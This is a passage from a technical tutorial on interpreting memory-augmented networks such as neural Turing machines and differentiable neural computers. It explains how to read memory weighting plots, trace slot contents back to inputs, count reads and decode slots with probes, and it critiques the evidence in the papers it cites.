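A diagonal means the head moved by the same number of slots at every step. In a write plot, it usually means consecutive inputs went to neighbouring slots, although confirming that the head wrote something requires checking the add vectors. The slot where the diagonal starts often has no significance. The 2014 paper doesn't specify where the heads begin, and implementations differ. In *Implementing Neural Turing Machines*, Collier and Beel (2018) learn the starting weightings during training, while Faria and Candido Junior start every head on the first slot. If a diagonal runs off one edge of the plot and continues from the opposite edge, the head has wrapped around the memory table.

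When a diagonal repeats over the same slots, the head has gone through them again in the same order. Reading doesn't change the contents of a neural Turing machine's memory, but a write head that repeats its diagonal alters whatever it stored the first time.

Blur has at least two causes. If a line gets wider and fainter over time, the shifts are probably imprecise. Graves and colleagues give the example of a head that puts weight 0.8 on staying still and 0.1 on moving in each direction. Without sharpening, the spread of its weighting grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 20 steps, the standard deviation is two slots and the brightest slot has a weight of about 0.2. Instead of sharpening, Faria and Candido Junior set very small shift weights to zero when they run the trained network, and rescale the rest. If the blur fills a single time step and the line is sharp before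 and after it, the more likely cause is a content lookup that matched several slots about equally well.

A dark band is a group of slots with weights near zero throughout. Slots that are dark in both plots are probably unused. Slots that are bright in the write plot but dark in the read plot hold something that the network stored but did not retrieve. The brightness scale can be misleading, though. Suppose a read puts half its weight on one slot and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining 127. Each of those gets about 0.004 and looks black, but together they supply half of the vector that the read returns. Published plots may also omit slots, as in the copying plot of Graves and colleagues, which shows only part of the table.

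### Copying once and copying repeatedly

The plot for the copy task has two sharp diagonals. The write head moves forward one slot per vector while the input arrives. The read head goes through the same slots in the same order during the output, and the vectors it reads match those the write head added.

Graves and colleagues inferred a short program from this plot. The network writes each vector at the head's position and advances by one slot. At the end marker, it returns to the starting slot, then repeatedly reads a vector, outputs it and advances. It uses a content lookup to jump back to the start and shifts for all other moves. The plot supports this account well because it shows that the reads visit the same slots in the same order as the writes and return the vectors written there.

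If the read head stayed on the same slot for an extra step, that would explain the duplicated vector in the 120-vector copy, and the plot would show a short flat segment in the read diagonal.

In the repeat copy task, the network receives a sequence of up to ten vectors and a repeat count, and must output the sequence that many times, followed by an end marker. The published plot shows one diagonal of writes followed by six diagonals of reads. It also shows a bright spot at the bottom of the read weightings, away from the sequence. Graves and colleagues think the head uses the slot it marks to return to the start of the sequence, like a "goto" statement in a computer program. If they are right, a slot can be read regularly without holding an input.

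The repeated diagonals don't show how the network counts. When Graves and colleagues asked for more repetitions than the network had seen in training, it kept copying fairly accurately but lost count, emitting an end marker after every repetition beyond the eleventh. The read weightings would presumably look equally regular before and after that point. Graves and colleagues suspect that the network failed because it received the number of repeats as a single number, which doesn't generalise easily beyond the training range.

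### Associative recall

The associative recall task is harder to interpret, and it shows why the write plot and the add vectors are needed. The network receives a list of items. Each item consists of three random six-bit vectors, and a delimiter symbol separates it from the next. The network then receives one of the items again and has to output the item that followed it. Training used lists of two to six items.

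The published plot comes from a network with an LSTM controller and one head. During the three output steps, the head reads three neighbouring slots, which hold the three vectors of the correct answer, and it appears to have jumped straight to them. This is puzzling because the query contains the previous item, and the answer's random vectors have nothing in common with it. A content lookup with the query as its key should therefore find the wrong item. The read plot alone might suggest that the network had counted the items or stored each one with a copy of the item before it.

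The write plot shows that the head also writes when a delimiter arrives, which neither guess predicts, although a delimiter carries no data to remember. The add vectors for these writes have real content that differs from one delimiter to the next, so the slots can't simply be recording that a delimiter appeared. Graves and colleagues found that the key the network used for its lookup after the query corresponded to the vector it had written at the delimiter after the queried item.

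They concluded that the network writes a compressed summary of the last three vectors at each delimiter. The table below illustrates this for three items, using invented slot numbers and omitting the delimiter before the first item.

| Slots | Input at the time of writing | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | Three vectors of item 1 | Those vectors |
| 3 | Delimiter | Summary of item 1 |
| 4, 5, 6 | Three vectors of item 2 | Those vectors |
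| 7 | Delimiter | Summary of item 2 |
| 8, 9, 10 | Three vectors of item 3 | Those vectors |
| 11 | Delimiter | Summary of item 3 |

If the query is item 2, the controller recomputes the summary of item 2 and uses it as the key, which best matches slot 7. The head then shifts forward one slot at a time, first to slot 8, where item 3 begins, and then to slots 9 and 10.

The read plot doesn't show slot 7 because the lookup and the shift happen within one step, and the plot contains only the final weighting. Seeing the match requires saving the content weighting before the shift. Labelling a slot by the input that was present when the network wrote to it can also be misleading. That method would label slot 7 "delimiter", but the slot holds information about the three inputs before the delimiter, which the controller had kept in its hidden state.

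This explanation is convincing because it accounts for the jump, the writes at delimiters and the choice of key. It also implies that if slot 7 were erased before the query, the network should fail when asked what follows item 2 but still answer when asked what follows item 1. Graves and colleagues don't report testing this. The explanation applies only to the network in the plot. The network with a feedforward controller had four heads and generalised better, with nearly perfect results on lists of 12 items. That controller had no hidden state to keep the last three vectors in, so it must have produced any such summary differently, for example by reading the vectors back from memory.

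### Counting and sorting

In the dynamic N-grams task, the network sees a random sequence of 200 bits and has to predict each bit before it arrives. The probability that the next bit is 1 depends on the previous five bits. There are 2⁵ = 32 possible contexts of five bits, and each sequence has its own randomly drawn table of 32 probabilities. The network therefore has to estimate them as it goes along. If a context has so far been followed by $N_1$ ones and $N_0$ zeros, the best possible estimate is

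$$P(\text{next bit is 1}) = \frac{N_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}}{N_1 + N_0 + 1}$$

After three ones and one zero, for example, the estimate is 3.5/5 = 0.7.

The plot has no diagonals, and its pattern becomes visible only when one marks the steps where the same context occurs. Graves and colleagues marked two contexts, 00010 and 01111. Each time one of these occurred, the read head returned to the slot it had used for that context before. At the next step, after the network had received the following bit, the write head went to that slot too. The add vectors after a 1 were clearly anti-correlated with those after a 0. Graves and colleagues suggest that the network keeps one slot per context and uses it as a counter.

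They also noticed that the writes became fainter as a context recurred, and they propose that the slot may hold the ratio of ones to zeros instead of the two counts. This would fit the fading, because a count goes up by the same amount each time, while an estimate needs smaller and smaller corrections. If $n$ bits have already followed a context, $p$ is the current estimate and $x$ is the new bit, the formula above changes the estimate by $(x-p)/(n+2)$. The first observation closes half of the gap between $p$ and $x$, and the tenth closes one eleventh. A neural Turing machine can make exactly this correction by writing with full erasure and a weight of $1/(n+2)$, which would look like a fading spot in the write plot. This doesn't prove that the network does so, and its predictions never quite matched the optimal ones.

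One of the network's mistakes provides further evidence. Its prediction was clearly wrong when the context was 01101, and the head appears to have gone to the slot for 01111. If that slot holds the estimate for 01111, using it for 01101 should produce a wrong prediction. This error is a little like an experiment in which someone redirects the head on purpose, but it happened only once and under uncontrolled conditions.

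In the last of the five tasks, priority sort, the network receives 20 random vectors, each with a priority between −1 and 1, and has to output the 16 with the highest priorities in order. The write plot looks scattered because the inputs arrive in random order, while the read head moves through the memory in one direction. Graves and colleagues guessed that the priority determines where the network writes each vector. To test this, they fitted a linear function that predicts the slot from the priority, and its predictions closely matched the observed slots. The network therefore sorts mostly by writing each vector to the right slot and then reading the slots in order.

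They fitted a formula to the plot for only this one of the five tasks. They show the agreement as two plots side by side and don't report a numerical error. The linear rule is unlikely to be the whole method. If it spread 20 random priorities evenly over all 128 slots, at least two vectors would land on the same slot in about 79% of sequences. The network would need some way to keep them apart, and the version with a feedforward controller needed eight heads for its best performance. The plot doesn't show how the network handles such collisions.

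Most of these explanations rest on a plot of one test sequence from one trained network. Later replications have tested the networks' performance more than the explanations. Graves and colleagues did not release their code, and Collier and Beel found that many public reimplementations failed to reproduce the results. Collier and Beel's version learned copying, repeat copying and associative recall at about the published speed, but they report learning curves and no memory plots. Faria and Candido Junior trained ten neural Turing machines on each of six similar tasks and tested them on sequences up to three times as long as the training sequences. Only 35% of the runs achieved perfect accuracy. Networks trained in the same way can therefore differ in how well they solve a task, and a plot of the best run may not represent the others.

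### Reducing a weighting to one number

One way to go beyond a single sequence is to average over many. Averaging whole heatmaps is possible, but it is easier to reduce each weighting to one number first. The usual choice is the expected address, the sum of every slot's index multiplied by its weight:

$$p_t = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} i\,w_t(i)$$

The heatmap then becomes a single line for each head. In *Understanding Memory Modules on Learning Simple Algorithms* (2019), Wang, Zhou and colleagues objected to "shallow, single-case visualization" and averaged the plotted value over 500 sequences for a network that reverses its input.

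The expected address summarizes a weighting well when the weighting has one sharp peak. If half the weight is on slot 6 and half on slot 7, the expected address is 6.5, which is a fair description. But with half on slot 2 and half on slot 10, it is 6, a slot the head did not use. Averaging over sequences can cause the same error even if every weighting is sharp. If the head uses slot 2 in half of the sequences and slot 10 in the other half, the mean is again 6.

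Faint background weights also distort the expected address. Suppose a head addressing a table of 128 slots puts 0.9 of its weight on slot 0 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the whole table. The heatmap would show one bright cell at slot 0, but the expected address would be 6.35.

The expected address can also mislead when the table is circular. In a table of 20 slots, slot 19 is next to slot 0, but a head with half its weight on each has an expected address of 9.5, on the opposite side of the table. This can easily happen, for example in the network of Wang and colleagues, which had 20 slots and began writing at slot 17. As the head crossed the boundary, a smooth movement could look like a sudden jump through the middle of the table.

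Placing the slots around a circle and averaging their positions with the same weights solves the boundary problem. The direction of the average gives the address, and its distance from the centre shows how concentrated the weighting is, from 0 for an even spread to 1 for a single slot. For slots 19 and 0, the method gives an address of 19.5 and a distance of 0.99. For slots 2 and 10, it still gives 6, but the distance is only 0.31, which indicates that the address is unreliable. Neither average is useful in designs where neighbouring indices are unrelated, such as the differentiable neural computer.

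### Sorting slots and inputs by class

A network that classifies each input separately has no long sequence to plot, so researchers often put inputs on the second axis instead of time and sort both the inputs and the slots by class. If inputs mainly use slots of their own class, the plot shows bright blocks along the diagonal.

In *In-Place Gestures Classification via Long-term Memory Augmented Network*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2022) describe a network that recognises 11 gestures, such as squatting or walking on the spot, from a virtual-reality headset and two leg trackers. To respond quickly, the network uses only a fraction of a second of movement, so they gave it a memory of 65,536 slots with features of longer recordings from training. Each slot also stores the label of its gesture. They plotted the weights between 32 randomly chosen inputs and 32 randomly chosen slots, both sorted by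 label. The weights were higher where the labels matched, and they concluded that short inputs can recall the relevant long recordings.

Sorting doesn't create the match, since the same cells would have the same values in any order. However, training encourages it through one term of the loss, the quantity that training minimises. This term falls when an input's features are similar to stored features with the same label, and rises when they are similar to those with other labels. The network computes its read weights from the same similarity, so the blocks confirm that training achieved its aim but aren't evidence that the network discovered the classes by itself. The plot would be more informative if its inputs came from the seven participants whom Zhao and colleagues kept out of training, but their description doesn't say whether they did. A plot from a network trained without the extra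 loss term would also help.

The blocks may also make reads look more selective than they are. Zhao and colleagues say they use cosine similarity, and their formula has no key strength, so it limits how much a read can concentrate on the best-matching slots, as the published formula of the one-shot learning network does. With 65,536 slots, no slot can receive more than about 0.011% of a read's weight. If the 11 gestures had equal numbers of slots, at most about 42% of the weight could fall on the correct gesture, even with perfect separation, and the rest of the retrieved vector would come from other gestures.

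Their accuracy results are consistent with a modest role for retrieval. With six frames of input, the network reached 91.5% without the memory or the extra loss and 95.1% with both. It still reached 94.2% when it used the memory only to compute the loss, without retrieving anything. With ten frames of input and longer recordings in memory, retrieval added only 0.1 percentage points to the accuracy achieved with the loss alone. The features would presumably form similar class blocks with or without retrieval.

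Recent papers still include plots of this kind, some with better checks. *Vision Hopfield Memory Networks for Image Recognition* (2026) describes an image classifier whose slots hold features of labelled training images, arranged by class. Its plot shows the weight on each slot, averaged over all images of the first class. For two datasets with ten classes each, the highest weights were on the first 10% of the slots, which are reserved for that class. No pattern was visible for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, because the first class occupies only 1% of the slots.

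Arranging the slots by class determines where a bright block would appear, but not whether the network uses the right slots. The paper measures this directly by checking how often the highest-weighted slot belongs to the input's class. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the rate was 31% in the memory for image patches and 36% in the memory for whole images, compared with 10% by chance. On CIFAR-100, the rates were 1.9% and 7.8%, compared with 1% by chance. So at least for whole images, there was a match on CIFAR-100 that was not visible in the plot. For the five highest-weighted slots, the paper gives a chance level of 50% with ten classes. This is too high, because the chance that at least one of five random slots has the right class is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

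On CIFAR-10, the top slot belonged to the wrong class for roughly two thirds of the images, even though the averaged plot has a visible block in the right place. The classifier doesn't depend much on the top slot matching the image's class. In a separate comparison, its accuracy was 93.56% without retrieval and 93.94% with one retrieval step.

The index of the top slot was also unstable. After moderate noise was added to an image, the new top slot was among the original top five only about 20% of the time. Yet the contents of the old and new top slots remained similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 at a slightly higher noise level. A plot of indices alone would suggest that the network had retrieved something quite different. The paper doesn't report the similarity of two randomly chosen slots, so it is unclear how much of the 0.9 is due to all the slots resembling one another.

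A match is more informative when the training objective did not cover the groups in the plot. *From Adaptation to Generalization* (Çetinkaya, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses 150 learned slots to adjust medical images before another network outlines structures in them. Training included a loss that separates images from different sources, such as different scanners, but the plot uses eye images from two datasets that were absent from training. It highlights the 15 highest-scoring slots for each image. Images from the same dataset shared several of these slots, and the slots tended to differ between the two datasets.

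If each image used 15 slots at random, two images would share only 1.5 on average, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The result suggests that the separation extends to new sources. But it doesn't show that a slot stores the idea of a particular dataset, because the network chooses slots using the low-frequency part of an image. That part mostly reflects brightness, contrast and shading, which tend to be similar across images from one dataset. Çetinkaya and colleagues also trained a version without the separating loss to compare its accuracy. Plotting that version's slot use too would show how much of the pattern depends on the loss.

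Highlighting the top 10% affects this plot as well. It always selects 15 slots, whether their scores are far above the rest or barely different. The scores are plain cosine similarities, which can be negative, and the network multiplies each slot's contents by its score. A slot with a score of −0.8 therefore affects the result as strongly as one with 0.8, but it would never be highlighted.

Other plots show how often each slot is used instead of individual weightings. *Little by Little* (2025), on networks that learn several tasks in succession, plots how often each learned slot was active over a whole test set. On the first task, slots 0 and 11 dominated. The paper associates slot 0 with aeroplanes and slot 11 with background such as sky. Slot 11 was active more often only because background fills more of each picture than the aeroplane. After training on a second task, the pattern for the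 first task's images was almost unchanged, and those images hardly used the 16 slots added for the second task.

The paper shows only selected layers because averaging over all of them would smooth out their distinct patterns. That concern is reasonable, since slot 11 in one layer need not be related to slot 11 in another. But selecting layers also lets researchers pick the ones with the clearest patterns. Plotting every layer separately would avoid both problems.

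## Tracing a slot's contents back to the inputs

A write plot shows when a head wrote to a slot, but a slot can receive several writes, and each may erase part of what earlier ones left. Identifying which inputs contributed to the slot's contents therefore requires following every write to it up to the moment of inspection.

### What survives of each write

Graves and colleagues defined the write of the neural Turing machine for a single step, in which the head first erases and then adds. Applying their rule over and over, from the start of a sequence to step $T$, gives the whole history of slot $i$. The resulting formula isn't in their paper, but it follows from the published rule by substitution:

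$$\mathbf{m}_T(i) = \mathbf{m}_0(i)\odot\prod_{t=1}^{T}\left[\mathbf{1}-w_t(i)\,\mathbf{e}_t\right] + \sum_{s=1}^{T} w_s(i)\,\mathbf{a}_s\odot\prod_{t=s+1}^{T}\left[\mathbf{1}-w_t(i)\,\mathbf{e}_t\right]$$

All the products are elementwise. The first term is what remains of the slot's starting contents. Each term in the sum is what remains of one write. It is the vector added at step $s$, multiplied by its write weight and, for every later step, by 1 minus that step's write weight times its erase value. The most recent write has no later factors, so it remains in full. The formula also holds for the differentiable neural computer, which likewise erases and then adds.

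Suppose a slot starts empty. The head writes a vector $x$ to it with weight 0.9 and later a vector $y$ with weight 0.6. The result depends on the erase value at the second write:

| Erase value at the second write | Contents afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 (full erasure) | 0.36$x$ + 0.6$y$ |
| 0.5 | 0.63$x$ + 0.6$y$ |
| 0 (no erasure) | 0.9$x$ + 0.6$y$ |

The write heatmap is identical in all three cases. With full erasure, the later vector, $y$, has the larger coefficient, and with no erasure, the earlier vector, $x$, does. Each entry of the slot has its own erase value, so one column can hold mostly $y$ while the next holds mostly $x$.

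Small write weights also matter. If a head writes to a slot with a weight of only 0.01 at each of 100 steps, with the erase vector set to all ones, the slot keeps 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its original contents, even though the slot looks black throughout in a plot of the write weights.

The coefficients are easy to compute during a run. Each step multiplies all of a slot's existing coefficients by the new factor and appends the new write weight. For a 41-step copying run with 128 slots of width 20, this means storing at most 41 × 128 × 20 = 104,960 numbers.

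However, the coefficients do not measure how much information the slot holds about each input. If $y$ equals −0.6$x$, then 0.36$x$ + 0.6$y$ is zero, and the slot is empty even though both coefficients are well above zero. A long vector with a small coefficient can also contribute more to the sum than a short vector with a large one. The formula gives the exact amount of each vector in the sum, but a decoder may be unable to recover that vector from the slot.

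### Counting reads

La Rosa, Capobianco and Nardi (2020), in *Explainable Inference on Sequential Data via Memory-Tracking*, proposed a simpler method that needs no coefficients. It links slots to inputs and then counts how often the network reads those slots while it produces an answer:

1. At each input step, log every slot whose write weight is above the mean write weight for that step, and link it to the current input.
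2. At each step of the answer, log the $N_c$ slots with the highest read weights.
3. For each part of the input, count the logged reads of slots linked to it.
4. Rank the parts of the input by their counts.

In a blog post of the same title, La Rosa (2020) gives a small example. A story has four sentences with three, two, one and two words, and each word has its own slot, numbered 1 to 8. While processing the ending, the network mostly reads slots 2, 3, 5, 1, 5 and 7. The first sentence gets three of these reads, the second two, the fourth one and the third none, so the sentences rank in that order.

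The count is also biased toward longer sentences, because they occupy more slots. If the example's six reads had fallen on the eight slots at random, the first sentence would have received the most on average. Dividing each sentence's reads by its number of words ties the first two sentences at one read per word.

The threshold for writes is low. In a table of 512 slots, the mean write weight can't exceed about 0.002, so the log records weights of 0.01 and 0.9 in the same way. La Rosa and colleagues argue that a stricter threshold would add little, because usually only one or a few slots receive a substantial write. The log also doesn't record erasure. If two inputs go to the same slot, both are linked to it, even if nothing of the first remains. The method therefore works best when each slot receives one strong write and nothing afterwards, and La Rosa and colleagues altered the network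 to make this happen.

### Keeping one input step in each slot

*A Discussion about Explainable Inference on Sequential Data via Memory-Tracking* (La Rosa, Capobianco and Nardi, 2021) describes a simplified differentiable neural computer that differs from the original in three ways. The most important change is that the network writes by allocation alone, which favours unused slots. The original can also look up a slot by its content and revise it. In a story with several facts about one person, it might write to the same slot repeatedly, and a later read of that slot could not be attributed to any single sentence. In the simplified network, reading a slot also doesn't free it.

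La Rosa and colleagues' second change was to remove a loop through which old memory contents could pass into what the network writes next. In the original design, the controller receives the vectors it read at the previous step along with the next input. They also expected that, with the loop, consecutive reads would tend to return to the same slots.

The third change removes the temporal links. These links made training much slower and reduced accuracy in La Rosa and colleagues' tests. Removing them does not help keep inputs apart, and the researchers say it does not affect the tracking.

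In the unrolled formula, the first change keeps later write weights on a filled slot close to zero. The later factors then stay close to 1, and the slot holds little besides a single added vector. This lasts only while the table has free slots. In his doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, La Rosa (2024) notes that once the table is full, the network overwrites the slots it filled at the beginning of the sequence. He recommends a table large enough to prevent this.

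### A maze with a known answer

The first experiment used a task in which the relevant input is known in advance. An agent walks down a corridor of 25 steps to a T-junction, where it has to turn north or south. Every step displays a symbol for one of the two directions, but only one symbol, indicated by a number at the start, determines the correct turn. The network had 50 slots, enough for the whole corridor.

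After training, the agent consistently earned the highest reward. La Rosa and colleagues then checked whether either of the two slots it read most at the junction held the relevant step. They allowed two slots because the agent might read the slot for the starting number just as often. Even in the worst results from ten training runs, one of the two slots held the relevant step in at least 60% of cases, compared with 8% expected from picking two corridor steps at random.

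The misses are harder to explain. The 2020 paper mentions unstable training and the possibility that the network sometimes relies on its controller, an LSTM, instead of its memory. In the thesis, La Rosa attributes the variation to the controller carrying information forward, so that the slots for later steps also contain it. The match rate can't distinguish misses where the network didn't use its memory from misses where it did but the log pointed to the wrong step.

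The hits also don't show whether a heavily read slot determines which way the agent turns. To find out, one would have to alter the slot's contents.

### Stories with two endings

The second experiment used the Story Cloze Test, in which the network reads four sentences of a story, called premises, and chooses the sensible ending from two options. It was right on 72.1% of the test stories, the same as the LSTM-based model that La Rosa and colleagues used as their baseline. Accuracy was still 68.8% with the controller's direct contribution to the output set to zero, so the vectors read from memory were enough for most of the network's performance.

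La Rosa and colleagues ranked the premises by how often the network read their words while processing the ending it chose. They then gave the network only one premise and the two endings, and recorded how often it made the same choice as with the full story. They repeated this with an untrained network and with one trained on shuffled labels.

| Network | Best-ranked premise | Random premise | Worst-ranked premise |
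|---|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | 63.8% | 55.6% | 53.6% |
| Untrained | 56.0% | not reported | 55.4% |
| Trained on shuffled labels | 51.8% | not reported | 62.8% |

With two endings to choose from, a random guess would match the original choice half the time. If we assume each premise either settles the choice or leaves it to chance, the best-ranked premise settled it in about 28% of the test stories, a random one in 11% and the worst in 7%. The 50% baseline may be too low, since the untrained network reached about 56% with either premise. Both runs use the same endings, which can influence the choice regardless of the story.

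The gap of 8.2 percentage points between the best-ranked and the random premise is therefore modest but probably real. The gap was 8.5 points on the training stories and 13.3 on the development stories, a small set held out for tuning. In the untrained network, the best and worst premises did about equally well, which indicates the ranking reflects something the network learned.

Below first place, the ranking is little guide to results on the test stories. If the random premise came evenly from all four, its 55.6% is their average, so the premises ranked second and third must have averaged 52.5%, slightly less than the one ranked last.

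La Rosa and colleagues did not compare their ranking with two simple alternatives that could also explain part of the advantage. They mention earlier research showing that a model can do well on this task with just one of the premises. If the useful premise tends to be in the same position, always choosing that position might work as well as counting reads. Choosing the longest premise might too, since it has the most slots and often the most information.

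La Rosa and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that the best premises, which they call "prime implicants", are sufficient to reproduce the network's decision. In logic, a prime implicant is a minimal set of conditions that guarantees a result whatever the other conditions are. The best-ranked premise alone was not sufficient in 36.2% of the test stories, where the network changed its choice. In the rest, the network kept its choice when the other three premises were removed, but that doesn't guarantee it would keep it whatever replaced them. The paper also states that removing the best premises changes the prediction, but every experiment it reports keeps one premise and drops three, so none tests the effect of removing only the best one.

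An example in the 2021 discussion comes closer to such a test. In a story about two people who meet through a video game, the network gave the happy ending a probability of 89%. The four premises received 4%, 21%, 36% and 39% of the reads. When La Rosa and colleagues rewrote the fourth premise to say that the couple never met, the probability fell to 61%. Rewriting the third lowered it to 78%, and rewriting both made the network choose the other ending. These results fit the ranking by reads, but changing the second premise had no effect, even though it received 21% of them. The percentages therefore can't be used to measure influence, even in an example that La Rosa and colleagues picked to illustrate the method.

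With shuffled labels, the worst-ranked premise reproduced the network's choice more often than the best-ranked one. La Rosa and colleagues think the network had learned to pick the ending least similar to what it read from memory. If so, the premises it read most counted against the ending it chose. This limitation applies to read counts more generally, because they measure how often a network reads a premise, not whether that premise is evidence for or against the answer.

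The outcome also depends on $N_c$, the number of slots the method logs at each step. On the development stories, the best premise reproduced 75.6% of the choices when $N_c$ was 1 or 5, 73.3% when it was 10 and 71.1% when it was 25. The worst premise fell from 60.0% to 40.0% over the same range. When the log included every slot with an above-median read weight, the worst premise reproduced more of the choices than the best, 48.9% compared with 40.0%. Each of these percentages is a whole number divided by 45, after rounding. If they come from 45 stories, the difference between 75.6% and 73.3% is one story.

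### Why one write contains many inputs

Even with a perfect record of writes, we can trace a slot's contents only to the steps at which the network wrote them. With a recurrent controller, the add vector written at each step mixes the current input with earlier ones, because the controller computes it from its hidden state, which carries earlier inputs forward.

A simplified controller shows how a single write can combine several inputs. Suppose the controller's state is the current input plus half of its previous state, and it writes that state directly to memory. At the third step, it writes $x_3 + 0.5x_2 + 0.25x_1$. A log would record one write to the slot and link it only to $x_3$, although $x_1$ and $x_2$ also contributed. A real LSTM mixes its inputs through learned gates, so the mixture has no fixed coefficients.

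For this reason, the 2020 paper ranked sentences rather than single words. In the thesis, La Rosa reports that scores for individual steps were less reliable and could be highest for later steps, such as the punctuation at the end of a sentence. That would make sense if the slot for a full stop holds a summary of the sentence, as the slots for delimiters did in the associative recall network of Graves and colleagues. Grouping words into sentences corrects for mixing within a sentence, but not for information the controller carries from one sentence to the next. For example, the first slots of the third sentence may still contain material from the second.

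Memory tracking requires a table of stored steps. La Rosa and colleagues decided against applying it to an ordinary LSTM because an LSTM keeps no separate record of its steps.

A feedforward controller would avoid most of the mixing. It has no recurrent hidden state, so if it also doesn't receive earlier reads as input, each vector it writes can depend only on the current input. But it then couldn't store a word together with its context.

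The other option is to keep the recurrent controller and trace information back through it. *DeltaTrace* (2026) describes a method that runs a language model on the actual input and on a reference input, then distributes the difference in output among the input tokens in one backward pass through both memory and attention layers. It also cites MambaLRP (2024) and LaTIM (2025), two methods for recurrent state-space models. All three could complement a log of writes. However, *DeltaTrace* explains the probability of a response, so using it to trace a slot would mean making the slot's contents the target instead.

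### What a log of reads can't determine

Language-model agents face a similar problem when deciding which of their past notes to keep. The notes are stored as text, not as vectors in slots, but the agent has evidence that resembles a read log, namely which notes it retrieved for each task and whether it succeeded.

Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, proves that if the agent always retrieves the same number of notes, the log can't determine any note's value, however long it gets. In the simplest case, the chance of success is a baseline plus the values of the retrieved notes. If the agent always retrieves two notes, raising every note's value by 0.1 and lowering the baseline by 0.2 leaves every prediction unchanged. The log may still determine the differences between values, and so a ranking. But if two notes are always retrieved together, it can determine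 at most their total.

This second limit matters for memory tracking because the slots for neighbouring words hold overlapping controller states. They therefore match similar keys, and the network will often read them together. When it does, a researcher cannot tell from read counts which slot it needed. Tracking also starts with less information than Behnam's agent, because the counts don't reflect whether the answer was right. But unlike an agent in use, a researcher with access to the network can delete one of the two slots and run the same input again.

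### Memories built for tracing

After the 2020 work, the same group avoided the problem of mixed inputs by deciding in advance what each slot would hold. *Memory Wrap* (La Rosa, Capobianco and Nardi, 2021) attaches a table to an image classifier and fills each slot with the features of one training image. The classifier doesn't write to the table during a run, so the source of every slot is certain. The read weighting gives most slots a weight of exactly zero, so only the images with positive weights contribute to the retrieved vector. Of these, the images that the network assigns to the same class as the input serve as supporting examples, and those it assigns to another class show what it might have confused the input with.

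This identifies every training image the network retrieved, but not which parts of the current image mattered. The final layer also receives the current image's features directly and could in principle rely on them alone.

Tracing also works on memories that the network writes during a run. In fast-weight product key memory, a table that a language model updates as it reads, slots can be traced to individual tokens. *Kathleen Remembers* (Fountzoulas, 2026) uses a memory without slots, which adds all writes into a single vector of 2,048 numbers. Each write first shrinks the existing contents slightly, so a version of the unrolled formula applies. Here, though, the written vector is a fixed function of the current byte and the seven before it, and only the strength of the write is learned. Anyone who has the text can therefore recompute each write and subtract it.

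Fountzoulas tested this on filler text that contained five facts, each a random key with a six-letter value, followed by a question about one of them. To trace an answer, he removed each fact from the memory in turn and measured which removal most reduced the model's score for the byte it had produced. This identified the right fact for every correct byte, in texts of 512 bytes and in texts four times as long. In the shorter texts, removing a fact lowered accuracy on that fact from 82.5% to 4.3%, close to the chance level of 3.8%, while accuracy on the other four remained at about 84%. This is stronger evidence than a read count because it measures an effect on the output. However, it comes from one small model on an artificial task, and the perfect tracing rate covers only correct answers.

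The same subtraction is possible in a neural Turing machine. A researcher can record every add vector during a run, use the unrolled formula to calculate how much of a given vector remains in each slot, and subtract that amount. If the controller is recurrent, though, removing one write may not remove all trace of the input that produced it, because later writes may also contain information from that input.

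## Decoding what a slot contains

A record of writes shows which inputs went into a slot, but not what can still be recovered from it. To find out, researchers usually train a probe, a small model that predicts a label, such as the name of a station, from the slot's contents. If the probe predicts well on sequences it was not trained on, the contents carry information about the label.

### How a probe works

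The researcher runs the trained network on many sequences, saves a slot's contents at a chosen step of each one, and pairs every saved vector with a label. The network itself stays fixed. A common choice of probe is logistic regression, which turns weighted sums of the slot's entries into a probability for each label:

$$p(y \mid \mathbf{m}) = \mathrm{softmax}(A\mathbf{m} + \mathbf{b})$$

Only $A$ and $\mathbf{b}$ change during training. For slots of width 20 and nine possible labels, they contain 189 numbers.

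Researchers also have to decide which slot to save. A fixed index works if the network stores the same kind of item in the same slot every time. In a differentiable neural computer, the slot varies from run to run, so researchers pick it by its write or read weighting.

A probe's accuracy means little until one compares it with what guessing would achieve. The probe's average loss can be converted into an amount of information. *Probe with Participation Trophies*, a paper on language models, cites a decomposition of this loss by Zhu and Rudzicz (*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026)):

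$$\text{loss} = H(y) - I(y;\mathbf{m}) + \text{probe error}$$

$H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before the slot is read, and $I(y;\mathbf{m})$ is the information the slot's contents give about the label. The probe error is never negative, so $H(y)$ minus the loss is a lower bound on $I(y;\mathbf{m})$. With nine equally likely labels, $H(y)$ is about 3.17 bits. If the probe's loss on a large held-out set is 0.5 bits, the contents carry at least about 2.67 bits of information about the label.

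A high loss may mean either that the information is missing or that the probe cannot extract it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also distinguishes between information being present and a linear probe being able to decode it.

A weighting plot needs no labels and can reveal unexpected patterns, whereas a probe tests only for what its labels describe. But a probe can find information that a plot would miss. *ALER* (2026) describes an agent with a slot memory that walks through a maze and has to use cues seen in its corridors. The index of the slot it used most gave almost no information about the current cue, so a heatmap sorted by cue would show no clear pattern. The normalised mutual information between the two, which is 0 for unrelated quantities and 1 if each determines the other, was below 0.01 for both reads and writes.

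Probes on the agent's recurrent state, which is separate from its slots, show how much a probe's training data matters. In corridors of length 50, a probe trained at that length recovered the previous corridor's cue with a score of 0.98, while one trained at a different length scored 0.52. The state contained the cue in both cases, but its encoding changed with corridor length.

### Stations and lines in the Underground

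The differentiable neural computer's route-following task shows what a decoder adds to a plot. After the network had stored part of a map as triples, Graves and colleagues gave it a starting station, Victoria, and seven lines with directions, and asked it to output the route.

The network receives each station and line as a three-digit number, so a triple has nine digits. The decoder consists of nine logistic regressions, each of which predicts one of these digits. Graves and colleagues trained it on 40,000 write vectors, the vectors the network adds to memory, rather than on slot contents. They paired each write vector with the triple in the input at the same step. A write vector is nearly the same as the slot's contents if the slot was empty before the write and the write weight was close to 1, but the two can differ after an imprecise or repeated write.

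The most informative result comes from the last leg of the route, east on the Central line from Oxford Circus. The decoder interpreted the key for this lookup as a triple with no destination, and the slot with the highest read weight as the complete triple, including the destination, Tottenham Court Road. The network apparently used the incomplete triple to find the slot and obtained the missing destination from its contents.

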